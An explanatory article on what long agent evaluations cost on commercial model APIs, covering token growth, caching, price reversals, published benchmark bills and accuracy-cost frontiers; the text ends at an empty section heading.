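# The cost of long agent evaluations on commercial model APIs

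## What an agent evaluation is and how its bill adds up

An agent evaluation tests how well an AI agent carries out tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes an action, such as opening a file or running a test. A program executes the action and sends the result back as text, which the model uses to write its next action. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit. The scaffold is the program around the model, including its prompts, tools and control loop.

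A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with rules for scoring them. An attempt is one try by one agent at one task, and a run is one pass by one agent over the whole benchmark. Papers use different terms for these. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls an attempt a trial. Others call it a rollout or a trajectory, and many call it a run.

The laboratories that build the models run these evaluations, and so do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines the recorded games of two commercial models on the organisation's own benchmark. Universities build many of the benchmarks in the literature. For example, *TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026), from ETH Zürich, asked four agents to work out from sensor readings which physical property of a simulated mechanical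 system had changed.

A laboratory can test its own model on its own hardware. Most other evaluators use the leading models through an API, a paid interface that lets a program send text to a provider's model and get text back. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a large page of technical documentation is about 25,000.

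Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, recorded the token use of eight models working as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults from the code-sharing site GitHub. Each model made four attempts at each fault. An attempt used on average about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single question about a piece of code, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about a coding problem. Nearly all of the difference was input, the text that goes into the model, because of how the agent loop operates.

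### From tokens to dollars

Each call to the model has a price of its own:

*cost of a call = new input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price*

Input is everything the scaffold sends: instructions, the task, the history so far and the tool descriptions, which Anthropic also counts as input. Output is everything the model writes, and it has the highest price because the model generates it one token at a time. Cached input is text that the provider processed in a recent call and can reuse at a discount, which is called prompt caching. An attempt costs the sum of its calls, and a run costs the sum of its attempts. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of coding scaffolds, calculates cost this way, applying the three prices to the token counts that each scaffold logged for each call and adding up the results.

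Some providers also charge for putting text into the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to keep text for five minutes and twice the input price to keep it for an hour, so the formula that Bai and colleagues use for Claude models has a fourth term. Each piece of text is charged only once, unless the cached copy expires and the scaffold rewrites it, and the charge is small compared with the rest of the bill.

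### Why input grows with the square of the steps

A model retains nothing from one call to the next. For the agent to know at step 60 what it did at step 3, the scaffold has to send the record of step 3 again, along with everything else. Suppose that an attempt opens with S tokens of instructions and task, and that each step adds a tokens to the history. The first call then carries S tokens, the second S + a, the third S + 2a. Over n steps:

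*total input = n × S + a × n(n − 1)/2*

The first part rises in proportion to the number of steps. The second rises with its square, and in a long attempt it swamps the first. (Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential, which overstates it.)

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500. Suppose also that the prices per million tokens are $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. Over 100 steps, the input is 100 × 10,000 plus 2,000 × 4,950, or 10.9 million tokens. The history is only about 210,000 tokens long at the end, but the provider has processed most of it dozens of times. The output is 50,000 tokens, which costs $1.25.

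| Steps | Total input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.95 million | 25,000 | $15.38 | $2.59 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | 50,000 | $55.75 | $7.64 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | 100,000 | $211.50 | $25.24 |

In the last column, each token is assumed to cost full price the first time the scaffold sends it and the cached price every time after that. The column leaves out the charge for writing to the cache, which is about 26 cents at 100 steps at Anthropic's five-minute rate. Doubling the steps from 100 to 200 multiplies the uncached bill by 3.8 and the cached bill by 3.3.

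Reading something long early in a run is expensive for the same reason. If the agent opens a 25,000-token documentation page at step 10 and keeps it in the history, the remaining 90 calls include 2.25 million extra tokens, which cost $11.25 without caching and about $1.24 with it. Opening the same page at step 95 would cost well under a dollar with or without caching.

Caching lowers the price of the squared term but does not remove it. In the example, rereading the history starts to cost more than everything else combined at about 40 steps, and at 100 steps it makes up 70% of the bill. A larger discount delays that point, and discounts have grown. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for cached text on most of its models, but a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. At a fortieth instead of a tenth, with other prices unchanged, the 100-step attempt would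 cost $3.63, and rereading would not exceed the other costs until about step 175. For evaluations of moderate length on such a model, cost is roughly proportional to the number of steps.

Recorded bills have the expected composition. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of construction-finance tasks, reports that about 97% of all tokens were input and attributes this to the scaffold resending the growing history. *ReproBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, reports an average of 3.2 million tokens per attempt over about 48 calls, most of them cached history. The average attempt cost $0.89, though that figure includes two models that their providers were offering free. Bai and colleagues split Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts into five phases, from setting up to closing down, and found that cached reading was the largest item in dollars in every phase.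 In one attempt that they traced call by call, cached reading rose slowly and steadily, with spikes on top of it when the agent brought in something new by opening a file, running tests or writing a script.

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the growth more directly. In this benchmark, agents forecast, among other things, which papers will gather the most citations. The paper ran eleven models with limits of 15, 30 and 50 messages and recorded average total tokens at each limit. As the limit rose by a factor of 3.3, token use rose by a factor of 5.6 to 6.0 for the three Claude models; Claude Opus 4.5 went from 2.6 million to 8.2 million to 15.0 million tokens. Token use rose by factors of 3.3 and 3.4 for two Gemini 3 models from Google, about in proportion to the limit, and by no more than 1.7 for the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models.

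Ye and colleagues write that growth was often faster than linear, and their own numbers clearly support this for three of the eleven models. The other eight do not contradict the formula, which squares the number of steps an agent takes rather than the number it is allowed. An agent that has its answer after 12 messages costs the same under a limit of 15 as under one of 50, and models differ a good deal in how many of the permitted steps they use.

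### What else goes on the bill

Many current models write a chain of reasoning before each visible answer. Providers bill these reasoning tokens (also called thinking tokens) as output, though users often don't see them. On *AtariBench*, which has models play Atari games from screen images, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 17.18 million reasoning tokens and 2.85 million visible output tokens over 200 attempts. At the prices *AtariBench* (2026) uses, reasoning made up about $206 of a $522 bill. In the 100-step example above, 2,000 reasoning tokens per step would add $5 to the cached cost of $7.64, even if the scaffold dropped them from the history immediately.

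Scaffolds for long tasks often shorten the history as they go, usually by having a model summarise the older steps and continuing from the summary. Anthropic describes coding agents that work for hours and hand their context from one session to the next in written documents. Shortening the history stops total input from growing with the square of the number of steps. If the example's scaffold cut the history back to 10,000 tokens, summary included, after every 25 steps, total input over 100 steps would fall from 10.9 million tokens to 3.4 million. The uncached cost would drop from about $56 to $18, but the cached cost only from about $8 to $4, because most of the tokens saved would have been billed at the low cached rate and the provider charges full price to process each new summary. Writing the summaries also costs money, and the agent may need a detail that the summary left out, which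 adds the cost of finding it again.

Scoring can cost more than running the agents. Where no program can check the answer, evaluators often have a second model, the judge, read the record of the attempt and grade it. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models ask the right clarifying questions about a scientific computing problem, reports costs of about $151 for the judge and about $120 for the agents. The agents' figure leaves out one open-weight model (a model whose parameters are public), which ran on two A100 graphics processors with no API charge. Judge calls do not depend on each other and can wait, so they qualify for the half-price rate that providers give on large batches. When *EvalDetectBench* (2026) estimated the cost of replicating its tests of whether models notice that they are being evaluated, only the Anthropic judges had run at the batch rate. An agent's own calls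 are poorly suited to batching because each needs the result of the one before.

Some benchmarks also need a user for the agent to talk to, and a model usually plays that part. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants ask about preferences that a user has not mentioned. One model plays the user. A second checks whether each message the agent sends to the user asks about a standing preference. If it does, a third matches the question to a hidden list. One message from the agent can therefore trigger three more calls, none of them to the model under test.

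Tools may carry their own fees. Anthropic, for example, charges for each web search on top of the tokens. The machine that runs the task also adds to the bill. This cost can be trivial, as with *AtariBench*, whose games run on an ordinary processor and whose main cost is the API. It is substantial when the evaluator also hosts the model, because graphics processors cost money by the hour even while the agent waits for a test to finish. An evaluation of a self-hosted model reported as having "no API cost" still incurs this hardware cost.

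### Why list price predicts the bill badly

A price list gives dollars per token, but the bill also depends on how many tokens a model uses. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft Research, compared the costs of eight reasoning models on twelve sets of tasks, including mathematics, science questions, programming and agent tasks. The sets held more than 6,800 tasks, according to *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. In 32% of comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more.

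A comparison here means one pair of models on one whole task set. Eight models form 28 pairs, so twelve task sets make 336 comparisons, a count that *The Price of Thinking* (2026) confirms. Each cost is a total over many tasks, so the result does not rest on a few unlucky attempts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more over all the tasks.

The first version of the study, from March 2026, had nine task sets and no agents, and the share of reversals was 21.8%. The later rise may not be due to agents alone, because the choice of models changed as well. The first version does establish that reasoning tokens cause most of the reversals on single questions. When Chen and colleagues recomputed every bill with reasoning tokens priced at zero, the reversals fell by 70%. On one competition mathematics problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both reached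 the right answer in much the same way, but GPT-5.2 produced 1,023 output tokens and Gemini 3 Flash produced 12,335. Gemini 3 Flash's answer therefore cost 2.5 times as much, despite the model's lower list price.

The largest reversal they found, a factor of 28, deserves some caution. It compares Gemini 3 Flash, which always reasons, to Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended reasoning switched off, so it reflects a difference in settings as much as in models. On the same exam, the factor between two models that both reasoned was 6.2.

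An agent's bill also depends on how many steps it takes. Chen and colleagues found that one model may take ten times as many turns as another on the same task, and by the formula above those turns cost more than ten times as much. In an example from their data in the Hindustan Times article, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished a task in 85 steps for $1. Gemini 3 Flash, at a quarter of the price per token, took nearly 1,000 steps, cost $14 and failed. At equal token prices, the second attempt would have cost about 56 times as much as the first, for about 12 times as many steps. The newspaper acknowledges that this example may be an anomaly.

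Some models nevertheless use consistently more tokens than others. On the same software faults, Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model, used over 1.5 million more tokens per attempt than GPT-5. The ranking by token use stayed much the same on the 230 faults that all eight models repaired and on the 100 that none did, so the heavier users were not merely struggling longer with the hard cases. The models that used fewer tokens opened fewer files and edited less. Among those that used more, about half of all file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file.

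List price predicts the bill well when the evaluator fixes the number of calls in advance. *AttuneBench*, which measures emotional intelligence in conversation, makes every model answer the same sequence of calls. Costs per conversation ranged from $0.04 to $1.62, and *AttuneBench* (2026) attributes nearly all of that range to price per token. List price can also match the order of the bills by chance on less constrained tasks. On *RoTA-Bench*, a test of spatial reasoning, four OpenAI models used between 22.6 and 30.0 million input tokens each, and their estimated bills in *RoTA-Bench* (2026) follow the order of their list prices. But these are only four models from one company, and an evaluator who mixes providers or lets agents decide when to stop has less reason to expect the same match.

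Even the price per token is uncertain. Providers split text into tokens differently. *EvalDetectBench* found that, relative to one common tokenizer, the same text produced about 7% more tokens at Anthropic and 10% fewer at Google. Some providers also vary prices by time of day. *Claw-SWE-Bench* used peak rates throughout, and assumed a cached price of 20% of the input price for a model whose main price table gave none. Many published costs are calculated by multiplying token counts by the prices in a table, and the tables do not always match. *SCICONVBENCH* prices GPT-5.2 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while Chen and colleagues use prices 40% higher, $1.75 and $14, for the same model in the same season.

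A related shortcut is to count tokens on a cheap model and multiply by the prices of an expensive one. *CFAgentBench* uses token counts from the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to estimate that a sweep of 200 attempts would cost about $57 on Claude Opus 4.8. The estimate is useful as an order of magnitude, but it assumes that Claude would take the same number of steps and write as much at each step as DeepSeek. That assumption fails in a third of Chen and colleagues' comparisons.

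### The same task twice

The cost of an attempt varies even when the model, scaffold and task are fixed. Bai and colleagues made four attempts with each model at each fault. On average, the most expensive of the four cost about twice as much as the cheapest. At the extreme, attempts at the same task differed by a factor of 30 in total tokens. The factor of two is a better guide to an ordinary attempt than the factor of 30 that people quote, though four attempts will often miss the rare expensive one. The spread was widest on the faults that were already expensive. In the expensive attempts, agents repeatedly viewed and re-edited the same files, which lengthened the history for every later call.

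Part of this variation comes from the model itself, before it uses any tool. Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 competition mathematics problems. The largest number of reasoning tokens used on a problem was on average 2.6 times the smallest, and in one case 9.7 times. Because the wording of each problem was identical every time, no forecast based on the text could have predicted these differences.

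A Google spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that such fluctuation averages out over a large and varied workload, which is largely right for a benchmark total. If attempts are independent and the cost of each has a standard deviation equal to its mean, the total cost of 100 attempts has a standard deviation of 10% of its expected value, compared with about 32% for 10 attempts. Groups that can afford only a few attempts are therefore more likely to face an unexpected bill. Adding more tasks does not average out the cost differences between models.

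Token use is also hard to forecast from the task itself. Bai and colleagues compared it with professional developers' estimates of how long each fault would take to fix. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. About one in nine of the faults rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average fault rated at under 15 minutes. The agents' own forecasts were little better. When models could inspect the code before predicting their token use, none reached a correlation above 0.39, and all of them guessed too low, particularly on input tokens. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task.

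Task wording affects token use, and evaluators can control it. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) took faults from the same benchmark and rewrote their descriptions. When agents were given a plain prose description of the problem instead of a full specification, they needed 16.4% more turns to succeed and used 29.7% more tokens. The larger increase in tokens is again consistent with resending the history.

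The provider charges for failed attempts just as it does for successful ones. Models generally used more tokens per attempt on faults that none of them could repair than on faults that all of them repaired. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suspect that models cannot detect when a task is beyond them, so they keep searching and rereading. A benchmark hard enough to separate the best models is therefore likely to cost more per attempt than an easy one, and much of the money is spent on attempts that score nothing.

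## What published benchmark runs have cost

Discussions of the cost of agent evaluation usually start with *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025), a paper from the Princeton University project of the same name (HAL). It reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or an average of $1.84 per attempt.

The benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. On most of them, the team used task-specific scaffolds from earlier research. On three, it also tried its own general-purpose scaffold to see how much the choice of scaffold affects score and cost. Some of the nine models ran at two reasoning settings, which made twelve configurations, and each configuration normally ran once per benchmark. The team used hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, and the HAL software logged the tokens and cost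 of every call.

The average of $1.84 is a poor guide to the cost of any one benchmark. A run cost $13 on average on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on websites. The team tested 2025 models at the prices of 24 September 2025, and none of the nine is a frontier model now. Claude Opus 4.1 was the most expensive, at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the cheapest, at $0.10 and $0.40.

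HAL's total cost and its logged token count probably cover different things, so dividing one by the other does not give a usable price per token. The logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, which would put the price at $16 per million tokens. That is more than Opus 4.1 charged for input, and far too high for nine mostly cheaper models that used many more input tokens than output tokens.

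Medians are more useful for planning than the grand total. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tabulates the costs of HAL's runs. The median run cost $163 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, $140 on GAIA (165 questions that need web searches and reasoning) and $22 on an airline customer-service benchmark. The most expensive runs cost $1,600, $2,829 and $180 respectively. The medians for the seven benchmarks in the table add up to $790, roughly the cost of running a typical 2025 agent once on each.

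### Bills from 2026

Several evaluations from 2026 ran agents for hours at a time. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 36 research and engineering tasks, such as making code for graphics processors run faster. Each task had a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, and each model tried it three times. A single attempt at a task cost an average of $89.9 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $4.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models work at a command line for up to three hours per task.

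Other evaluations cover newer models. In Video2World (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos*), an agent turns a video of a person or robot handling objects into a working physics simulation. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents predict the ranking of laboratory experiments by outcome. Agents write code that produces a video in *VibeVideoBench* (2026), operate websites in *WebArena-Pro* (2026) and use a computer on behalf of different kinds of people in *PersonaCUABench* (2026). *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tests long web searches.

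| Benchmark | Models | Attempts | Cost per task | Total | Cached input priced at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, Kapoor and colleagues (2025 models) | 9 | 21,730 | $1.84 on average | about $40,000 | unclear |
| Research tasks, Li, Yang and colleagues | 7 | 756 | $3.9 to $89.9 | about $100,000, with further experiments | full price |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, Li, Li and colleagues | 15 | 1,145 | $3.71 to $397.16 | about $55,900 | full price |
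| Science Prediction Universe, Tu and colleagues | 12 | 1,300 | $0.22 to $65.91 | about $17,100 | cache price |
| *VibeVideoBench* | 9 | 2,151 | $0.32 to $15.38 | about $12,800 | cache price |
| Video2World, Tang and colleagues | 9 | 1,998 | $0.23 to $14.03 | about $9,700 | as billed, for seven agents |
| *PersonaCUABench* | 8 | about 2,960 | $0.26 to $3.26 | $4,737 | full price |
| LongSearchEval, Liu and colleagues | 16 | 1,600 | $1.13 on average | $1,812 | full price |
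| *WebArena-Pro*, coding agents | 4 | 1,200 plus retries | $0.55 to $2.30 | $1,581 | as recorded |

Ranges in the fourth column run from the cheapest model's average to the most expensive model's. The totals for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 and WebArena-Pro are sums over the models. Prices are not comparable between benchmarks because the tasks, models and pricing rules differ.

One or two models usually account for much of the total, so leaving out one expensive model can save more than leaving out half a dozen cheap ones. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 made up 63% of the Video2World bill, and the other seven agents together cost about $3,600. GPT-6 Astra made up 55% of the cost of the terminal benchmark. In Science Prediction Universe, GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort was one of thirteen configurations and accounted for 38% of the cost.

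Tu and colleagues attribute most of their 300-fold range in cost to token prices. Input tokens per attempt varied only sevenfold. The cheapest configuration used 2.6 times as many input tokens as Astra at medium effort but cost about 2% as much. Differences in token use explain the price reversals that Chen and colleagues found, but they rarely offset a hundredfold price gap.

The total would also have been higher if two of the models had not refused some tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the 100 tasks and Fable 5.1 refused 69, nearly always because of a safety filter for biological risk.

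On the terminal benchmark, the first, second and third hours of an attempt accounted for 18%, 31% and 51% of spending, because each step resent a longer history. If total cost had grown with the square of elapsed time, the shares would have been 11%, 33% and 56%. Between 83% and 99% of each model's bill was for tasks it never solved. Astra averaged $664 on an unsolved task and $101 on a solved one.

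### Why a published cost is rarely the amount paid

Four of the nine totals in the table include cached input at the full price of new input. This probably makes the total for the terminal benchmark several times too high. Li, Li and colleagues put Astra's cost at $397.16 for an average of 39.4 million tokens, or about $10 per million, which appears to be its full input price. In *VibeVideoBench*, 97% of Astra's input came from the cache. *VIVID* (2026), a study of video-editing agents, lists cached text at a tenth of the input price for all five models it priced.

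If both figures held for the terminal tasks, Astra's average attempt would cost about $50 instead of $397, and its whole run about $4,000 instead of the published $30,581. The estimate uses a cache rate from different tasks, but Tu and colleagues, who did apply cache prices, found a similar cost of about $65 per attempt for Astra at maximum effort, on tasks that allowed up to eight hours.

In one group of 192 attempts in *VIVID*, Claude Fable 5 read 274 million input tokens at an estimated cost of $607. Without the caching discount, the same work would have cost about $2,900.

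*PersonaCUABench* applies full list prices to every model, without the discount for cached input, so that the models are comparable. It notes that 68% of the input was cached and the real bill was lower. List prices are sensible for comparing models but bad for planning a budget, because they overstate the bill when input is cached.

Caching can also be expensive. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most expensive system in *VibeVideoBench*, and 76% of its cost came from writing text to the cache, normally a minor charge. The provider stored 2.3 million tokens per task over about 51 calls, and only 65% of the input came from the cache. That is a lot of text for one history, so the scaffold probably wrote much of it to the cache repeatedly, incurring a charge each time.

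Other pricing rules make simple estimates too low. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) applies double the input and cache prices and 1.5 times the output price to any Astra call with more than 272,000 input tokens. A long attempt can exceed that threshold without the evaluator noticing. Some prices are also temporary. *VibeVideoBench* used promotional rates for two Google models and calculates that Gemini 4 Argon would cost about $5.9 per task at the regular price.

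Readers can easily mistake these calculated costs for money spent. *Beyond a Better Score* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse physics data, makes the difference unusually clear by describing its costs as "API-equivalent token charges, not invoices". Liu and colleagues' $1,812 is an upper estimate, reconstructed after the runs from saved histories at uncached rates. The Video2World total uses the amounts billed by OpenRouter, an API reseller, for seven agents and list-price equivalents for two, with each agent's average multiplied by 222 tasks. Even an exact bill may differ from what the evaluators paid. For example, OpenAI gave HAL free credits for testing OpenAI's models.

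Published totals also leave out much of the spending that led up to them. HAL's team paid for a set of customer-service runs, then threw the results away after finding that the scaffold contained examples from the benchmark. Tu and colleagues ran pilot attempts to choose their tasks, repeated 29 of the tasks to measure variation and ran 208 attempts on private tasks. None of this spending is in the $17,100. *Frontier3DBench* (2026), in which agents build three-dimensional scenes, gives costs of $21.17 per task for Claude Opus and $5.58 for Astra, but counts only the final successful attempt at each task. *WebArena-Pro* includes retries in its costs.

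Most of the money in the $100,000 study seems to have gone on experiments beyond the main attempts. At the published averages, the main attempts by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0 come to about $16,000. Even if the remaining two models had each cost as much as Opus 4.7, all 756 attempts would come to about $35,000. In the other experiments, Li, Yang and colleagues gave agents experience from earlier attempts and tried different scaffolds. A group that budgets only for the main results table could run out of money well before finishing its paper.

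API totals seldom include the cost of hardware. The $17,100 for Science Prediction Universe excludes the graphics processor that each attempt had to itself for up to eight hours. For Video2World, scoring the nine agents took 286 hours on an L40S graphics processor. Even at $2.50 an hour, a common assumption for the more powerful H100, that would cost about $700, much less than the $9,700 in API charges.

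### Checking the EvalEval survey

Hardware accounts for very different shares of the cost of running two older OpenAI benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey linked to the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes the sharing of evaluation data, gives the costs of both. MLE-bench sets an agent 75 machine-learning competitions and allows 24 hours on a graphics processor for each. One run takes 1,800 processor hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour, and the API adds about $2,800. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers. The API costs about $8,000 for the agent and $1,320 for the judge, while 240 processor hours cost $360. Both sets of figures are for OpenAI's o1 models, which are long out of date, so they are no guide to a budget today.

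The survey's main HAL figures match the original: 21,730 attempts, about $40,000, and the prices of Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The $2,829 maximum for a GAIA run matches Ndzomga's table. Several of the survey's other statements are not supported by the sources.

Ndzomga's second total, $46,000 for 242 runs, adds up the costs of HAL's own published runs. The Hugging Face article calls this an "independent reproduction" of HAL, but Ndzomga is one of HAL's co-authors and did not rerun anything. Ndzomga attributes the higher total to runs that the HAL team added after the paper. The two totals largely count the same spending, so their agreement is no evidence that the first is right.

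The article also describes the $40,000 as covering "all 81 cells", one for each pairing of a model and a benchmark. But HAL did not run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, and it ran many other pairings more than once, with different scaffolds or reasoning settings, so dividing the total by 81 would not give a meaningful cost per cell.

Some of the survey's comparisons mix different kinds of cost. It lists RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, at $140 to $840. That range is exactly the cost of 56 to 336 hours on H100 processors at $2.50 an hour and includes nothing for the agent's tokens, but the survey lists it in the same column as the full cost of PaperBench. The survey also estimates that testing six models three times each on MLE-bench would cost nearly $100,000. This assumes every model would have the same API bill as o1-preview, which is unlikely given how widely API costs differ between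 models on every benchmark in the table above.

The survey also makes a smaller error, overstating the savings from using fewer tasks. It credits Ndzomga's method with a two- to 3.5-fold reduction, but the method removes 44% to 70% of tasks, which would give a 1.8- to 3.3-fold reduction. These errors don't change the survey's general point that agent evaluations have become expensive for small groups.

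### Cheaper scores and dearer frontier models

Whether this expense is growing depends on what an evaluator wants to measure. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, studied prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They took the token counts that the research organisation Epoch AI had recorded when running benchmarks and multiplied them by the lowest prices on offer at each date. They then fitted this equation:

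*log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time*

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y/(1 − Y)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. β₂ measures how fast the cost changes when the score is held fixed.

Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of reaching a given score fell each year by a factor of 5.3 on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), 11.7 on competition mathematics and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's summary figure is a five- to tenfold fall each year.

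Only SWE-bench Verified involves agents, and its estimate is the weakest, with 13 data points and a 90% interval that runs from a rise of about 50% a year to a 32-fold fall. The evidence that agent evaluations at a fixed standard are getting cheaper is therefore much weaker than the headline suggests.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Only five to seven data points per benchmark support this trend, so the exact rates are uncertain too.

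The two trends are compatible because they follow different models. The first follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while the second follows the best model available at the time, which is often larger and reasons at greater length. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the record costs ten times as much as before.

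At these rates, a score that cost $1,000 to reach would cost $100 to $200 a year later, while a run of the new best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000. Groups that can work with last year's level of ability would save money, but most work on emerging risks requires testing the newest models, so it would become more expensive.

Their data end in November 2025, but the 2026 bills allow some later comparisons on identical tasks. On the terminal benchmark, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, from August 2026, outperformed Kimi K2.6, from April, at about a fifth of the cost ($3.71 per task against $18.70). hy4 cost less partly because it was slow, completing fewer than 80 steps in three hours.

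At the top of the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 tasks at $67.60 per task, and the newer GPT-6 Astra solved 37 at $397.16. Tang and colleagues found a similar increase in cost between the two models on Video2World, from $1.39 to $6.40. These comparisons fit both trends, but they cover too few pairs of models to show whether either trend has sped up or slowed down since 2025.

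## Reporting accuracy together with cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that benchmarks that rank agents by accuracy alone reward spending. A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so an agent that can check its own work can keep trying until an answer passes. Their extreme example is AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which solved close to 0% of problems without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if one of the system's ten best answers was right.

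On a leaderboard that lists only accuracy, the million-retry version looks like a better system, although it is the same system and only costs more to run. The gains come slowly, and the last doubling took a thousand times as many tries. They also depend on the agent recognising a correct answer. Where no automatic check exists, the agent has to choose among its own attempts, for instance by majority vote. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which such methods stopped improving after several hundred samples.

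### Simple baselines against complex agents

Kapoor and colleagues reran three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with example tests that an agent can run before submitting its answer, which is scored on other tests. LDB debugs code that fails, LATS searches through alternative solutions, and Reflexion writes a critique of its failed attempt before trying again.

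The paper compared them with deliberately crude baselines. "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times, stopping once the code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, on later tries. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one each time the code fails. The table gives averages over five runs of each agent.

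| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one try | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the accuracy of the best complex agent at less than half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored about five points lower. The cost gap was wider with older versions of the GPT models, at $360 for LATS and $3.88 for warming.

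None of the papers that introduced the three agents reported cost as a headline figure, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new agent with these baselines on HumanEval. Gains that researchers credited to planning or reflection may therefore have come from extra attempts. Kapoor and colleagues want even researchers who don't care about money to control for cost, because otherwise they can't tell whether a gain came from a better design or from more attempts.

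The experiment doesn't show whether planning and reflection help. GPT-4 solves about 90% of HumanEval in one try, which leaves little room for a better design to improve the score. According to the paper, such techniques may still help on harder tasks like those in SWE-bench.

### The Pareto frontier

A common way to show both measures is to plot each agent's accuracy against its cost and mark the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on both. Take four invented agents:

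| Agent | Cost per attempt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.50 | 30% |
| B | $2.00 | 36% |
| C | $3.00 | 60% |
| D | $4.00 | 58% |

D is off the frontier because C is cheaper and more accurate. B stays on it because A is less accurate and C costs more. The plain frontier is therefore A, B and C.

HAL, like the 2024 paper before it, uses a stricter version. Someone with many tasks can send each task to A or to C at random. If a share p of the tasks goes to C, then on average:

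*cost per task = (1 − p) × $0.50 + p × $3.00*

*accuracy = (1 − p) × 30% + p × 60%*

With p = 0.6, the mixture costs $2.00, the same as B, but solves 48% of tasks instead of 36%. On the plot, the mixtures of any two agents fill the straight line between them. The outer boundary of all these lines is called the convex hull, and B is not on it. HAL also includes the point of zero accuracy at zero cost, because anyone can choose not to use an agent.

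Mixing suits a company with thousands of interchangeable tasks and a total budget. It doesn't help someone who can spend at most $2 on each task, because the tasks that go to C cost $3. For that person, B is the best of the four.

A frontier drawn from averages can also depend on very small differences. In the HumanEval results, LDB is on the frontier because its average accuracy is 0.1 percentage points higher than warming's, at 2.6 times the cost. The accuracy of all five warming runs fell within LDB's range.

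### What HAL found

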